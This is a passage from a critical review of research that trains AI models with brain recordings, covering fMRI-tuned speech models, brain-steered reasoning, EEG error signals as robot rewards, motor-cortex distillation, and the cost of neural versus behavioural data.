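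Other experiments have extended the method beyond English stories. Freteault and colleagues (2025) tuned general audio networks on large amounts of fMRI data from individual people, and Negi and colleagues (2025) tuned language models on fMRI data from bilinguals. Kapitonova and Ball report that the audio networks improved on several hearing tasks and the language models improved on multilingual tasks. These results make it less likely that the benefit depends on one set of podcast recordings, but they don't show whether an artificial teacher model would have worked as well.

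### Slow recordings and fast ones

An fMRI image blends several seconds of brain activity, from detecting a consonant to understanding the sentence. ECoG, which records from electrodes on the surface of the brain, can separate these stages. In *Temporal Precision Matters*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used ECoG to tune three speech models, with separate time windows for the brain's processing of speech sounds and its later processing of language. Training on the later window gave larger gains in higher language regions. Keeping the full time course improved brain prediction by 7–17% over averaging the signal over time, so the timing contains information that a model can learn from.

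Performance on other tasks improved or stayed the same, a much weaker result than the one for brain prediction and closer to what Schwartz and colleagues had found with BERT. ECoG recordings are scarce. Podcast, the public collection that Zhang and colleagues used, contains recordings from nine patients during half an hour of listening.

Vaidya and colleagues therefore asked whether fMRI data, which is slow but plentiful, could substitute for faster but scarcer electrical recordings. They tuned WavLM on fMRI from three people who had each listened to between 17.8 and 19.7 hours of stories, with a separate model for each person. Then they froze the models and used them to predict the Podcast recordings, which came from other people listening to a different story. They predicted the strength of electrical activity between 70 and 200 cycles per second, sampled 20 times a second.

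The tuned models predicted the electrode recordings better than the original WavLM did. The improvement was largest in auditory cortex, where responses change fastest. Sampling once every two seconds cannot capture fluctuations faster than 0.25 cycles per second, yet the power of the prediction error fell by 0.602% above this limit, compared with 1.16% below it.

Slow fMRI signals can teach a speech model about fast features of sound because the model receives the audio at full speed, and the fMRI only affects which features it emphasises. If a brain region responds to rapid changes in pitch, its blood signal will be higher in passages with many such changes. A model can learn from this that rapid pitch changes matter, and then follow each one in the audio. Vaidya and colleagues add that the fast activity they predicted is probably the electrical signal most closely related to the blood response.

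The tuned models performed about as well when the fMRI sampling rate was halved to one image every four seconds, because the discarded fast part of the signal was mostly noise. Each doubling of the number of stories improved performance by roughly the same amount. Performance rose with the number of stories at 176 of the 219 electrodes that WavLM already predicted reasonably well.

Still, an error reduction of about 1% is small. The reported *p*-values are extremely low partly because the tests treat 1,268 electrodes as separate observations, though they come from nine people hearing one podcast. The direction of the effect is believable, but the *p*-values probably overstate how certain it is.

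### A better model of the brain is not always a better model

The experiment with slow and fast recordings measured only how well models predict brain responses. That is valuable for neuroscience and for devices that decode speech from electrodes, but it doesn't show whether WavLM got better at recognising speech. Ying and colleagues' comparisons also measured only brain prediction. Their LoRA adapters improved it in all nine models they tried, raising the correlation by between 0.032 and 0.066.

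Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, compared 36 audio models with fMRI from people listening to 165 everyday sounds. Models with better overall scores on six music, speech and environmental sound tasks also predicted brain responses better, with a correlation above 0.8. One model grew steadily more brain-like during training, although it was trained only to fill in missing audio. Getting better at audio tasks therefore seems to make a model more brain-like, even without brain data. This is a reason to expect that making a model more brain-like would improve its performance on those tasks, but doesn't show that it would.

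*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict fMRI responses in language regions poorly while keeping their ability to model text. Across more than 200 datasets that test grammar, meaning, reasoning and discourse, these models did substantially worse than matched models that predicted the brain responses well.

This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. But language regions respond to grammar and meaning, so a model can become bad at predicting their responses by losing information about both, and it will then fail tests of both. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* therefore shows that the brain and the models use overlapping information. To show that recordings can teach a model something new, an experiment has to improve a model that is already good, as Moussa and colleagues did.

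### Reasoning as a target

The process supervision that Mineault and colleagues propose should matter most for reasoning. A child who answers a logic puzzle correctly may have reasoned or guessed, and a brain scan might show which.

Using brain recordings to improve language models' reasoning faces two difficulties: the models already learn from text in which people write out their reasoning, and the signal of interest may be faint. *Far from the Shallow* separated the parts of language models' representations that reflect vocabulary, grammar, meaning and reasoning, and used each to predict brain activity. The part linked to reasoning predicted activity that peaked later, at around 350 to 400 milliseconds, and extended beyond the classical language regions. The models' ordinary representations predicted brain activity mainly through the shallower features, which masked the contribution of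 the reasoning part. A model tuned on such recordings without this separation could get much better at predicting brain activity without learning anything about reasoning.

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, avoided some of this by choosing problems with almost no ordinary meaning. Ten adults had solved 70 logic problems made with invented words while in a scanner. Each problem had three premises and a conclusion to judge true or false. Some were syllogisms about category membership, and others were about orderings, such as who is taller than whom. The adults got 86.4% right, and ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored between 71.4% and 97.1%.

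The models' representations accounted for about 76% of the explainable variance in brain regions involved in deduction, but only about 27% within syllogisms or orderings alone. Much of the higher figure therefore comes from telling the two types of problem apart, which is easy and has little to do with solving them.

### Steering a model with a scan

Xiao and colleagues first fitted a linear map from a layer's activity *x* to a person's brain response *y*. They then calculated how to change *x* so that the mapped activity would resemble the response more closely. If similarity is measured as minus half the squared distance, for illustration, the direction is

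$$g = W^{\top}(y - Wx)$$

The fitted map also has a constant term *b*, the same for every problem, so *y* = *Wx* + *b* + *e*, where *e* is the error. Substituting this gives *g* = *W*ᵀ*b* + *W*ᵀ*e*. Xiao and colleagues deliberately left *b* out of the similarity, so *W*ᵀ*b* remains in the direction and pushes every problem of one type the same way.

In the first experiment, they took problems that six of the models had answered wrongly and pushed the activity in the middle layers along these directions, within a limited range. Using directions from all ten people, they could correct every wrong answer. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each problem has only two possible answers, so any push that changes a wrong answer makes it right, and the experimenters had to know which answers were wrong.

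The comparison with controls is more informative. Replacing the fMRI data with random numbers worked much less well, as did using random directions. Signals from brain regions involved in deduction worked better than signals from language regions or from regions active in demanding tasks generally. Directions derived from the fMRI data of people who had solved more problems also tended to work better.

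They then averaged the successful directions and applied the average to new problems. Four of the six models improved. The other two did not, perhaps because they had made too few mistakes to learn from. This is a fairer test, but the average included only directions that had produced correct answers, so it contained some information about the answers as well as the brain data.

Finally, Xiao and colleagues trained the steering into the models' weights and tested the models on newly generated problems. Accuracy improved on problems that reordered the premises or added more of them. Most models also improved on propositional logic, which deals with "if" and "or" and was not in the scanner task. The largest gain in the study was 13 percentage points. The researchers report that the gains add to those from training on written answers.

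It is the most interesting positive result for reasoning so far, but I don't think it shows yet that models are learning how people reason. Leaving out the constant term made the directions better, so part of the useful effect depends on a person's average response rather than the response to a particular problem. Reassigning real responses among problems of the same type would preserve that average and show how much the problem-specific part contributes, which random numbers cannot show.

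Logic is also an easy case for ordinary training, because a program can generate unlimited problems with answers known to be correct. Brain data would be more useful for tasks where no such program exists.

### The null result on moral judgement

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained the models on fMRI data recorded while people judged stories about wrongdoing, on written moral judgements from the public ETHICS benchmark, or on both. Larger models did better on the benchmark and predicted brain responses better, but fine-tuning did not significantly improve the brain predictions.

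Moussa and colleagues' models first learned to predict brain responses better, and then also did better at other tasks. The moral models seem to have failed at the first step. If a model hasn't learned anything from the recordings, its moral judgements can't show whether the recordings contained anything useful.

Mineault and colleagues favour **too little data** as the explanation, and the speech results support it, since the gains shrank as the amount of fMRI data fell. An experiment that needs a new story for every judgement also collects far fewer responses per hour than one in which people just listen. The logic experiment, which used only 70 problems, is a partial counterexample. But Xiao and colleagues fitted a simple linear map and kept the directions that led to correct answers, which needs much less data than teaching a model to predict the brain.

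The fMRI signal may also have been unsuitable. Someone judging a story in a scanner is reading, imagining the people involved, deciding and preparing to press a button, and fMRI mixes the activity from all of these. Moral judgement also draws on the default mode network, where Epp and colleagues found that the blood signal often changes in the opposite direction to oxygen consumption. More hours of the same recordings would reduce the noise but solve neither problem.

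The third possibility is that brain data add nothing to what models can learn from text. People often write about right and wrong, and ETHICS contains their judgements directly. Brain data may indeed add nothing, but the null result is poor evidence for that, because the result would have been the same if the data held a useful signal that the models failed to learn.

A better experiment would record a few people for many hours and first check whether tuning improves predictions of their brain responses to new moral stories. If tuning doesn't improve these predictions, the problem lies in the data or the signal. If it does, but the model's judgements are still no better than those of a model trained on the same people's written answers, the third explanation becomes much more likely. For now, a shortage of usable data seems the most likely cause, followed closely by the choice of signal.

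### The size of the models

Most evidence that brain-tuning improves performance comes from small models. The speech models had about 90 million parameters, and the moral judgement experiment used models from the BERT family, which have at most a few billion. Xiao and colleagues used models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Ying and colleagues used models with up to 104 billion, but Ying and colleagues measured success by how well the models predicted brain responses.

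The companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish how large those models are. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model that anyone can download. It has about a trillion parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the speech models and nearly ten times as many as the largest model Ying and colleagues adapted.

Larger, stronger models have less room to improve. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, answered 68 of the 70 logic problems correctly before any tuning. Current models also reason at length in text before they answer, and the only such model in Xiao and colleagues' steering experiments was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. Steering moved its written reasoning towards correct conclusions. Testing a much larger reasoning model would require harder problems and new scans of people solving them.

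## Training robots with error signals and motor-cortex recordings

An engineer who wants a robot arm to lift a can from between a bottle and a loaf of bread has to give it a reward function. The simplest kind, called a sparse reward, rewards the arm only when the can reaches its goal. An untrained arm almost never gets the can there, so it learns almost nothing. A dense reward scores every movement, for example by its distance from a good path, but someone has to work out that path and write a new rule for every task.

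Researchers have tried to fill this gap with brain recordings in two ways. One uses the EEG of a person watching the robot as a reward. The other uses recordings from motor cortex, a region that helps control movement, as a target for the internal activity of the robot's controller.

### From a scalp voltage to a reward

An error-related potential appears in the EEG shortly after a person notices a mistake, including one made by a machine. The response is involuntary, so a person watching the machine doesn't have to press buttons or fill in ratings. It reflects the person's view of what the machine did, whereas dopamine signals seem to track an animal's own rewards.

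The method usually has five steps:

1. People wearing EEG caps watch a robot perform actions that the experimenters have already marked as right or wrong.
2. A classifier learns to tell the two apart from a second or two of EEG after each action.
3. A new robot starts learning. After each of its actions, the classifier estimates the probability *p* that the watcher noticed an error.
4. A program converts *p* into a number and adds it to the ordinary reward.
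5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the formula

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

where *r*ₑₙᵥ is the sparse reward for the task and *α* is the weight on the human feedback. With a weight of 0.3, a movement with a *p* of 0.9 loses 0.12 points and one with a *p* of 0.1 gains 0.12. When the classifier has no idea, *p* is about 0.5 and the reward hardly changes.

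### How a mediocre detector can still teach

Single-trial EEG is noisy, so the classifier makes many mistakes. Suppose a learning robot makes 1,000 movements and 200 of them are wrong. The classifier has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, so it flags 150 of the wrong movements and 200 of the 800 correct ones. Only 150 of its 350 flags (43%) mark real errors, so an engineer who stopped the robot at every flag would stop it unnecessarily more than half the time.

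The same detector works much better as a reward. If each flag subtracts one point, a wrong movement loses 0.75 points on average and a right one loses 0.25. The robot can learn from this half-point difference without information about which flags were correct.

That gap equals the sensitivity plus the specificity minus one, no matter what share of movements are wrong. If the robot improves until only 5% of its movements are wrong, about 86% of the flags will be false alarms, but the gap will still be half a point.

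A worse detector mainly slows learning, because the robot has to average over more attempts to find out which of two movements is better. At 75% sensitivity and specificity, six attempts at each movement are enough to make the expected gap between their average scores twice the standard deviation of the noise. At 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points and the robot needs 48 attempts at each.

### When the mistakes depend on the situation

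This reasoning assumes that the detector is equally unreliable everywhere. Suppose instead that it partly responds to surprise. The robot usually passes close to the bottle and sometimes clips it, which the watcher has come to expect. Occasionally it lifts the can high over everything, which is safe but startling. The 1,000 movements might then divide like this:

| Situation | Wrong movements flagged | Right movements flagged |
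|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 142 of 180 (79%) | 160 of 750 (21%) |
| Surprising right movements, expected wrong ones | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| All | 150 of 200 (75%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

The bottom row is the same as before, so a test of overall performance would show nothing unusual about this detector. But in the middle row, the robot loses an average of 0.8 points for moving safely over the top and only 0.4 for clipping the bottle, so it will learn to clip the bottle. More practice won't help, because averaging removes random noise but not the bias.

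Surprise is only one possible cause of a detected error signal. Watchers' eyes follow a fast-moving robot arm, so a classifier could learn to detect the arm's speed from traces of eye movements in the recordings. Watchers' expectations also shift as the robot improves, which could change the classifier's error rates while the robot is still training.

The detector needs to flag the wrong movement more often than the right alternative in each situation the robot faces. Experimenters could check this by showing people both expected and unexpected movements, some right and some wrong, and reporting the detector's error rates for each combination, because a single accuracy figure cannot show whether the detector fails in particular situations.

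### Early work, 2015 to 2021

Kapitonova and Ball cite two studies as evidence that error-related potentials can be used to teach control policies. Iturrate and colleagues (2015) did this in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, and Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues (2017) did it in a paper on interaction between people and real robots. Kapitonova and Ball also report that Akinola and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated robot learning via human brain signals*, used decoded feedback to make a robot learn navigation faster.

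Most of these systems had only simple choices to make. Later researchers cite *Accelerating reinforcement learning using EEG-based implicit human feedback* (Xu et al., 2021) as an example of learning with a small set of possible actions or simple locomotion. Detection is easier when a robot can only turn left, turn right or go forward, because each action starts at a clear moment and a watcher can judge it separately. Many of the early systems also treated the signal as binary, and many had to recalibrate the detector for each user.

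An arm with seven joints is harder to train with error signals because it moves continuously, and a bad grasp may result from a slight turn of the wrist a second earlier. A detector that needs two seconds of EEG cannot identify which part of the movement the person objected to. If the arm receives ten commands a second, each two-second window covers 20 commands.

### Simulated robot arms and replayed EEG

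Two experiments from Korea University applied the method to such arms. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) simulated an arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The EEG came from a public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng (2019), in which 12 people watched a real robot do things they didn't expect.

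The researchers trained each person's classifier on the other 11 people's recordings. This test is demanding but useful, because a robot that works with new users without a calibration session is far more practical. Accuracy was typically between 70% and 90%, though for some people it was barely above chance. These figures are hard to interpret without the detector's sensitivity and specificity. If one movement in five is wrong, a detector that never flags an error is 80% accurate but gives the robot nothing to learn from, while the 75% detector above is useful.

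The program converted each probability into a reward of 1 − *p*, added the task reward, and trained the arm for 150,000 steps. It repeated this five times for each person's data. By the last third of training, the results were as follows:

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (1 = as short as the ideal path) | Deviation from the ideal path (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
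| Sparse plus EEG | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense, written by hand | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues say the EEG-trained arm performed comparably to the arm trained with the dense reward. Success rates varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.4) that the two may not differ reliably, but the arm with the dense reward did better on average on every measure. The EEG-trained arm's improvement over the arm with the sparse reward is much clearer.

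In the experiment that used the 0.5 − *p* formula, Kim and colleagues trained a similar simulated arm for 250,000 steps. With the extra training, the arm succeeded 22% of the time on the sparse reward alone. Adding EEG feedback raised this to 37% at a weight of 0.3, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14%. In the other experiment, the best weight was the highest one tested, 0.7.

The different formulas probably don't explain this disagreement. A reward of 1 − *p* is always 0.5 higher than a reward of 0.5 − *p*, and if every episode has the same length, a constant bonus can't change which behaviour scores best. Training time and chance are more likely explanations. An engineer therefore can't take a weight from either experiment and expect it to work on another robot.

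At a weight of 0.5, the arm also had the fewest collisions on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong, noisy feedback makes the arm overcautious, and that this could suit jobs where safety matters most. The formula may also encourage caution. A harmless movement with a *p* of 0.1 earns 0.2 points at that weight, so if finishing the task earned one point, hovering in a safe place for five steps would earn as much.

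### Nobody watched the simulated arm

In both experiments, the feedback came from stored EEG rather than a live recording. The program fed stretches of it to the classifier while the simulated arm moved. Neither paper gives the rule for matching stretches to movements.

The meaning of the results depends on how the program chose the recordings. If it chose an "error" recording whenever the simulator registered a bad movement, the evaluation of the arm came from the simulator, and the EEG only added realistic noise. That would still be a useful result, because it would show that an arm can learn from a reward as unreliable as these detectors. But if the program played the recordings in order, the reward was unrelated to the arm's movements, and something else must have caused the improvement.

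Neither experiment included a shuffled control, which would help here as it did in vision. The researchers could replay the same recordings in random order and see whether the arm still learned faster. Both experiments also used the same 12 people, so the second doesn't test the method on new people. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis on the experiment with the red can and adds no separate evidence.

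The replayed data also can't support the claim that the arm learned people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping a comfortable distance from obstacles, because the people in the dataset never saw this arm or these obstacles. The researchers judged paths against an ideal route they had defined in advance.

In a live version, a person would have to watch for more than four hours to complete a single training run of 150,000 steps at ten commands a second, or almost seven hours for 250,000 steps. Their attention would fade well before then, and the error signal would weaken as it did. It helps that the learning algorithm stores and reuses past movements, and an engineer could ask for feedback on only the most informative ones.

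The watcher could press a button instead, which interrupts them more than EEG does but would probably be far more accurate. Neither experiment compared the two methods. EEG is easier to justify when people cannot use a button because they are paralyzed or their hands are busy.

### Encord and Zander Labs

*Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a July 2026 TechCrunch report, describes a commercial project that records people doing manual tasks. It takes place in a warehouse in San Leandro, California, owned by Encord, a company that produces training data for robots. A worker there pulls blocks out of a Jenga tower while wearing a headset with a camera and brain-wave sensors. Zander Labs, a German neuroscience start-up, made the headset.

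Here the worker performs the task instead of judging a robot. The companies want to mark moments in the recording when the worker noticed an error, formed an intention or was surprised. Dir.bg's *Могат ли мозъчните вълни да направят роботите по-умни?* adds hesitation and confidence to the list. Lukas Gehrke, a neuroscientist at Zander Labs, says the amount of brain activity could also show developers which moments of a task need the most effort from a model. Fong and colleagues used a similar method for photographs, in which brain responses determined how much each training example counted.

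Recording demonstrations avoids some of the trouble with live feedback, because a worker takes the tower apart once and any number of robots can learn from the recording without anyone watching them. Zander Labs' *AI that understands, adapts to, and evolves with us* says that the company combines brain data with context to detect mental states, though this is the company's own account of its product. If the company can separate surprise from error, as its list of mental states implies, that would also address the bias described above.

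The project has not reported any improvement in a robot. According to Сизов, Encord calls it a trial run. The company plans to build a first dataset with brain-wave labels, test it on its customers' robot models, and then decide whether to collect more.

*脑电波会成为物理AI的下一个突破口吗？* (钟, 2026) reports an estimate by Vineeth Velmurugan, Encord's head of robot learning, that video with dense written descriptions, such as "the right hand tightens the bolt", is worth 100 times as much as ordinary first-person video for training a specific task but costs only 20 times as much to make. The estimate does not refer to brain-wave data.

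Jenga is a difficult setting for EEG because people tense their jaw and hold their head still before a risky move. A signal that seems to show concentration could therefore come partly from their muscles. Encord is also testing forearm sensors that record muscle activity, to work out where the hand is when the camera can't see it. Robots trained on video and these forearm signals would be a good baseline. If adding brain waves to the training data doesn't improve the robots' performance, the headset isn't worth its cost.

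BrainCo, a company that started in brain-computer interfaces and rehabilitation, has a similar plan. eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* reports that BrainCo's system combines robot data, human demonstrations, simulations and EEG. BrainCo believes robots could learn from the EEG why people do things as well as what they do, though this too is so far only the company's hope.

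### Motor cortex as a teacher

EEG feedback contains no information about how to move a particular joint, but recordings from inside motor cortex might. Distillation normally means training one network to imitate another. In Kapitonova and Ball's method, which they call neuro-distillation, a monkey's brain takes the place of the network being imitated.

The study used public recordings of three macaques reaching for targets with one hand. It grouped the reaches into 36 kinds, mostly by direction and distance, and averaged the recorded neurons' activity for each kind in 40 ten-millisecond steps. It then reduced the recordings to 12 main dimensions and kept the four-dimensional part that best predicted the position and velocity of the monkey's hand. The result is a four-dimensional path for each kind of reach.

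The students controlled a simulated arm that had two joints and six muscles and moved in a plane. Each had 0.4 seconds to bring its fingertip to a target ten centimetres away and hold it there. One student was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries an internal state from one moment to the next. It received updated information about the arm at every step. The other was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It issued all 40 sets of muscle commands at the start and couldn't correct itself afterwards.

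The training loss combined the distance from the target with a canonical correlation term that rewarded the student's internal activity for correlating with the monkey's. The researchers trained each student on 28 kinds of reach, with 100 random starts per setting, then tested it on the other eight kinds and on eight new directions that had not been used to build the teacher.

The table gives the median squared error on the trained targets, in square millimetres. The movement teacher used the monkey's recorded hand position and velocity instead of the neural activity.

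| Student and monkey | Reaching task only | Shuffled cortex | Movement teacher | Cortical teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, monkey 1 | 58.4 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 33.7 |
| GRU, monkey 2 | 60.7 | 50.1 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| GRU, monkey 3 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| Transformer, monkey 1 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Transformer, monkey 2 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Transformer, monkey 3 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

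Errors were 12.9% to 72.5% lower with the cortical teacher than with the reaching task alone. The reductions were almost as large for the eight kinds of reach left out of training (11.0% to 72.2%) and for the new directions (13.4% to 66.0%).

Squaring the errors makes these differences look larger than they would to someone watching the arm. The 72.5% reduction corresponds to a typical error along each axis of 2.9 millimetres instead of 5.6, about half. The 12.9% reduction corresponds to 7.0 millimetres instead of 7.5.

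The improvement depends on matching each reach with the right activity. Students that learned from shuffled recordings did worse than students with no teacher in half of the rows above. Random signals and a hand-designed teacher that represented the target's direction as a point on a ring were both far less useful than correctly matched recordings. The evidence that matching matters is clearer here than for clean accuracy in vision, where shuffled recordings produced most of the gain.

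### A narrow win over recorded movement

The movement teacher came much closer to matching the cortical teacher. In 18 comparisons, covering two students, three monkeys and three sets of targets, the cortical teacher had the lowest median error in ten and the movement teacher in the other eight.

The cortical teacher's lead comes from monkey 2. It did better than the movement teacher in all six comparisons for that monkey, but in three of six for monkey 3 and one of six for monkey 1. On the trained targets, the movement teacher's errors were about 16% higher than the cortical teacher's when averaged as ratios over all six rows of the table, but about 2% lower when monkey 2 was excluded.

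Kapitonova and Ball also ran significance tests that pooled results from all three monkeys and both students. The cortical teacher was significantly better than the movement teacher on trained targets and new directions, but not on the eight kinds of reach left out of training. Because these tests resampled the random starts, they show that the result would probably recur with more students trained on the same three monkeys, but not that it would recur with a fourth monkey. The advantage came mostly from one of the three, which is a weak basis for predicting that it would.

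The two teachers also covered different periods for monkeys 2 and 3. Their neural recordings began 200 milliseconds before the hand moved, while the movement teacher described the reach itself. Motor cortex is active before a movement starts, so the cortical teacher may have helped by giving the student earlier information about the movement. For monkey 1, both teachers covered the reach itself, and the movement teacher usually worked better. This could be a coincidence, since the animals also did different tasks, but building every teacher from the same period would be an easy way to test whether timing made the difference.

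The narrow margin isn't surprising. The researchers had kept only the part of the neural activity that best predicted hand position and velocity, so both teaching signals mostly contain information about the same movement. The cortical signal can still add the way a brain arranges that information over time.

### Untangled activity

The brain's arrangement may have the benefit of low tangling, which means that similar states of activity don't lead in very different directions. A controller's internal activity at each moment is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and this point traces a path during a reach. If the path crosses itself, like a figure of eight drawn on paper, the point at the crossing leads in two directions, and a small disturbance there can send the controller down the wrong branch. Lifting one strand off the paper removes the crossing, so the two moments no longer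 share a point.

Kapitonova and Ball measured tangling at each point *i* as

$$Q_i = \max_j \frac{\lVert \dot{\mathbf{x}}_i - \dot{\mathbf{x}}_j \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j \rVert^2 + 0.1\,s^2}$$

where **x** is the internal state, **ẋ** is the speed and direction of its change, and *s*² is the total variance of the states. The score is high if some other point *j* is close by but moving in a very different direction. The small term in the denominator prevents division by zero when two points coincide.

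Russo and colleagues found in 2018 that activity in motor cortex has low tangling, and that networks with less tangled activity tolerate more internal noise. GRU students trained with the cortical teacher had 48% to 68% less tangling than those trained on the reaching task alone, although the loss did not directly penalize tangling. They also made smaller errors when the researchers added noise to their inputs about the arm and the target, at every noise level and for all three monkeys.

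All the other teachers, including the random ones, reduced tangling as the cortical teacher did. The movement teacher reduced it more than the cortical one for monkey 3, and it gave about the same protection against noise for monkeys 1 and 3. Across the 21 combinations of teacher and monkey, lower tangling went with lower reaching errors (a rank correlation of 0.69), but this could just mean that better-trained controllers have less tangled activity. To show that tangling matters, an experiment would have to change it while keeping the rest of the teacher the same, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

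### From the simulation to a robot

The simulated arm is very different from a robot that lifts a can. It has two joints, moves in a flat plane and doesn't touch anything. It also has muscles, which most robots don't. The training program could calculate exactly how each muscle command would change the arm's final position, which engineers can rarely do for a real machine handling objects. Every student had just 700 updates, so some of the gain may be faster learning that a longer training run on the task alone would match.

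Both authors work for a company, NeuroMentum AI, and for a research centre at the University of Freiburg. The company has an interest in a positive result, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. That interest isn't evidence of bias, and some of the authors' choices worked against their own method. They tried several controls in preliminary tests and chose this version of the movement teacher because it was the strongest. They also kept every training run, including those that went badly. The recordings are public, so another laboratory could repeat the work without access to monkeys.

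The closest earlier work is by Almani and colleagues (2025), who fitted some of the units in a controller for a simulated body to the firing rates of individual recorded neurons. According to Kapitonova and Ball, this improved predictions of neural activity at new cycling speeds, but Almani and colleagues wanted a faithful model of motor cortex and did not establish that the fitting improved control of movement.

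In the workshop paper *Brain2Model Learning*, Aquino and colleagues (2025) trained networks to make decisions that depend on memory, and aligned the networks' internal activity with patterns derived from recordings of single human neurons. They used a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs of network and brain patterns together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Kapitonova and Ball report that this improved learning. The result extends the idea from movement to decisions, where there is no recorded hand path to use as an easier-to-obtain training signal. People's choices would be the nearest substitute, but they contain much less detail. Electrodes that can isolate single human neurons require surgery, however, so these recordings are limited to a small number of patients and to what those patients have agreed to.

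## How much neural data exists and when it is worth collecting

Brain recordings are expensive, and the cheaper kinds tend to contain the least information. Anyone planning to train a network on them has to consider what other data the same budget would buy. The main alternative is behavioural data, which records what people say, choose, click on or look at.

### Bits per second

Mineault and colleagues think one niche for neural data is supplying more bits of information per dollar than behaviour does. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. They cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across many languages, and that many kinds of visible behaviour convey less than about 10. For comparison, they collected the rates that brain-computer interfaces had reached in people by 2024.

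| Recording | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the brain | Decoding speech | 8.69 and 13.33 |
| Electrodes in the brain | Moving a cursor | 8.00 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| fMRI | Identifying a picture | 3.24 |
| EEG | Spelling | 1.31 |
| EEG with flickering letters | Spelling | 16.86 |
| Functional ultrasound | Decoding an intended movement | 0.087 |

The ultrasound figure comes from a very small volume of brain, and Mineault and colleagues expect larger fields of view to raise it substantially. They also mention a thin film of electrodes, not yet used in humans, whose recordings identified visual stimuli at 45 bits per second.

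Implants have become somewhat faster since then. In October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that one participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous record of 10.39. Chip.pl warns that the figure comes from Neuralink's own technical publication and that laboratories use different tasks and formulas. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports over 200 bits per second for that company's implant, on a benchmark the company designed itself. The two companies' rates therefore can't be compared directly.

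### A high rate can add nothing

These rates measure how well a decoder recovers a message that the experimenters already know. If the decoder has to choose among *N* equally likely options and is right with probability *p*, a common formula for the bits per choice is

$$B = \log_2 N + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{N-1}$$

Suppose a person in a scanner looks at photographs from ten categories, and a decoder identifies the category correctly 90% of the time. The formula gives 2.54 bits per photograph. But these bits add nothing to an image classifier's training set, which already includes the label and therefore all 3.32 bits needed to pick one category out of ten. Now suppose a decoder can also use the recording to guess, with 60% accuracy, whether a particular dog looks more like a wolf or a fox to the person. This gives only 0.03 bits, but it is the only information from the recording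 that the labelled photograph lacked.

The quantity that matters for training is the conditional information

$$I(R;\,T \mid X, Y)$$

which is how much the recording *R* reveals about the target *T* (here, how people represent the photograph) to someone who already has the stimulus *X* and the label *Y*. The rates in the table don't measure this. An fMRI decoder that recovers text at 6.95 bits per second recovers words that an engineer could simply have given to the language model.

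EEG with flickering letters is an extreme case. Each letter on the screen flickers in a different pattern, and activity in the visual cortex follows the flicker of the letter the person is looking at, which lets the decoder identify the letter. The information rate is high because engineers designed the screen to produce a signal that is easy to decode, and an eye tracker could recover much the same information. Mineault and colleagues accept that such results are less relevant to training AI systems.

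A recording with a low data rate could also be valuable. One bit a minute about whether a driver had noticed a cyclist might be more useful to a self-driving car than thousands of bits about the road, which its cameras already capture.

### The price of a bit

For a rough cost comparison, suppose that a scanner costs 600 dollars an hour, including staff, and sustains the text-decoding rate without interruption. Suppose also that an online worker earns 15 dollars an hour and chooses among three options every five seconds.

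| | Scanner | Online worker |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per hour | 6.95 × 3,600 = 25,020 | 720 × log₂3 ≈ 1,141 |
| Dollars per hour | 600 | 15 |
| Bits per dollar | About 42 | At most about 76 |

The worker's figure is a maximum, reached only if every choice is reliable and all three answers are equally likely. If a worker gives the typical answer only two-thirds of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, each choice provides a third of a bit about the typical answer, and the yield falls to 16 bits per dollar, well below the scanner's.

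The scanner's figure is also too high, because it ignores the time needed to fit the decoder. According to Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts*, volunteers for a 2023 fMRI text decoder each spent 16 hours in the scanner, and the data did not seem to transfer between people. At 600 dollars an hour, that costs 9,600 dollars per person before the decoder recovers any new text. If each person then spent another 16 hours in the scanner, the whole project would yield 21 bits per dollar.

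So the ranking depends on assumptions that reasonable people could set differently. The content of the bits probably matters more. A worker who judges a fox to be more like a wolf than a cat provides information that category labels don't contain. If only 5% of the scanner's bits were new to the network, it would provide about two useful bits per dollar. Some of the worker's answers are also redundant, since any trained network can pick out the truck from a fox, a wolf and a truck. But the experimenters can choose harder sets of pictures.

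### Similarity judgements as a training signal

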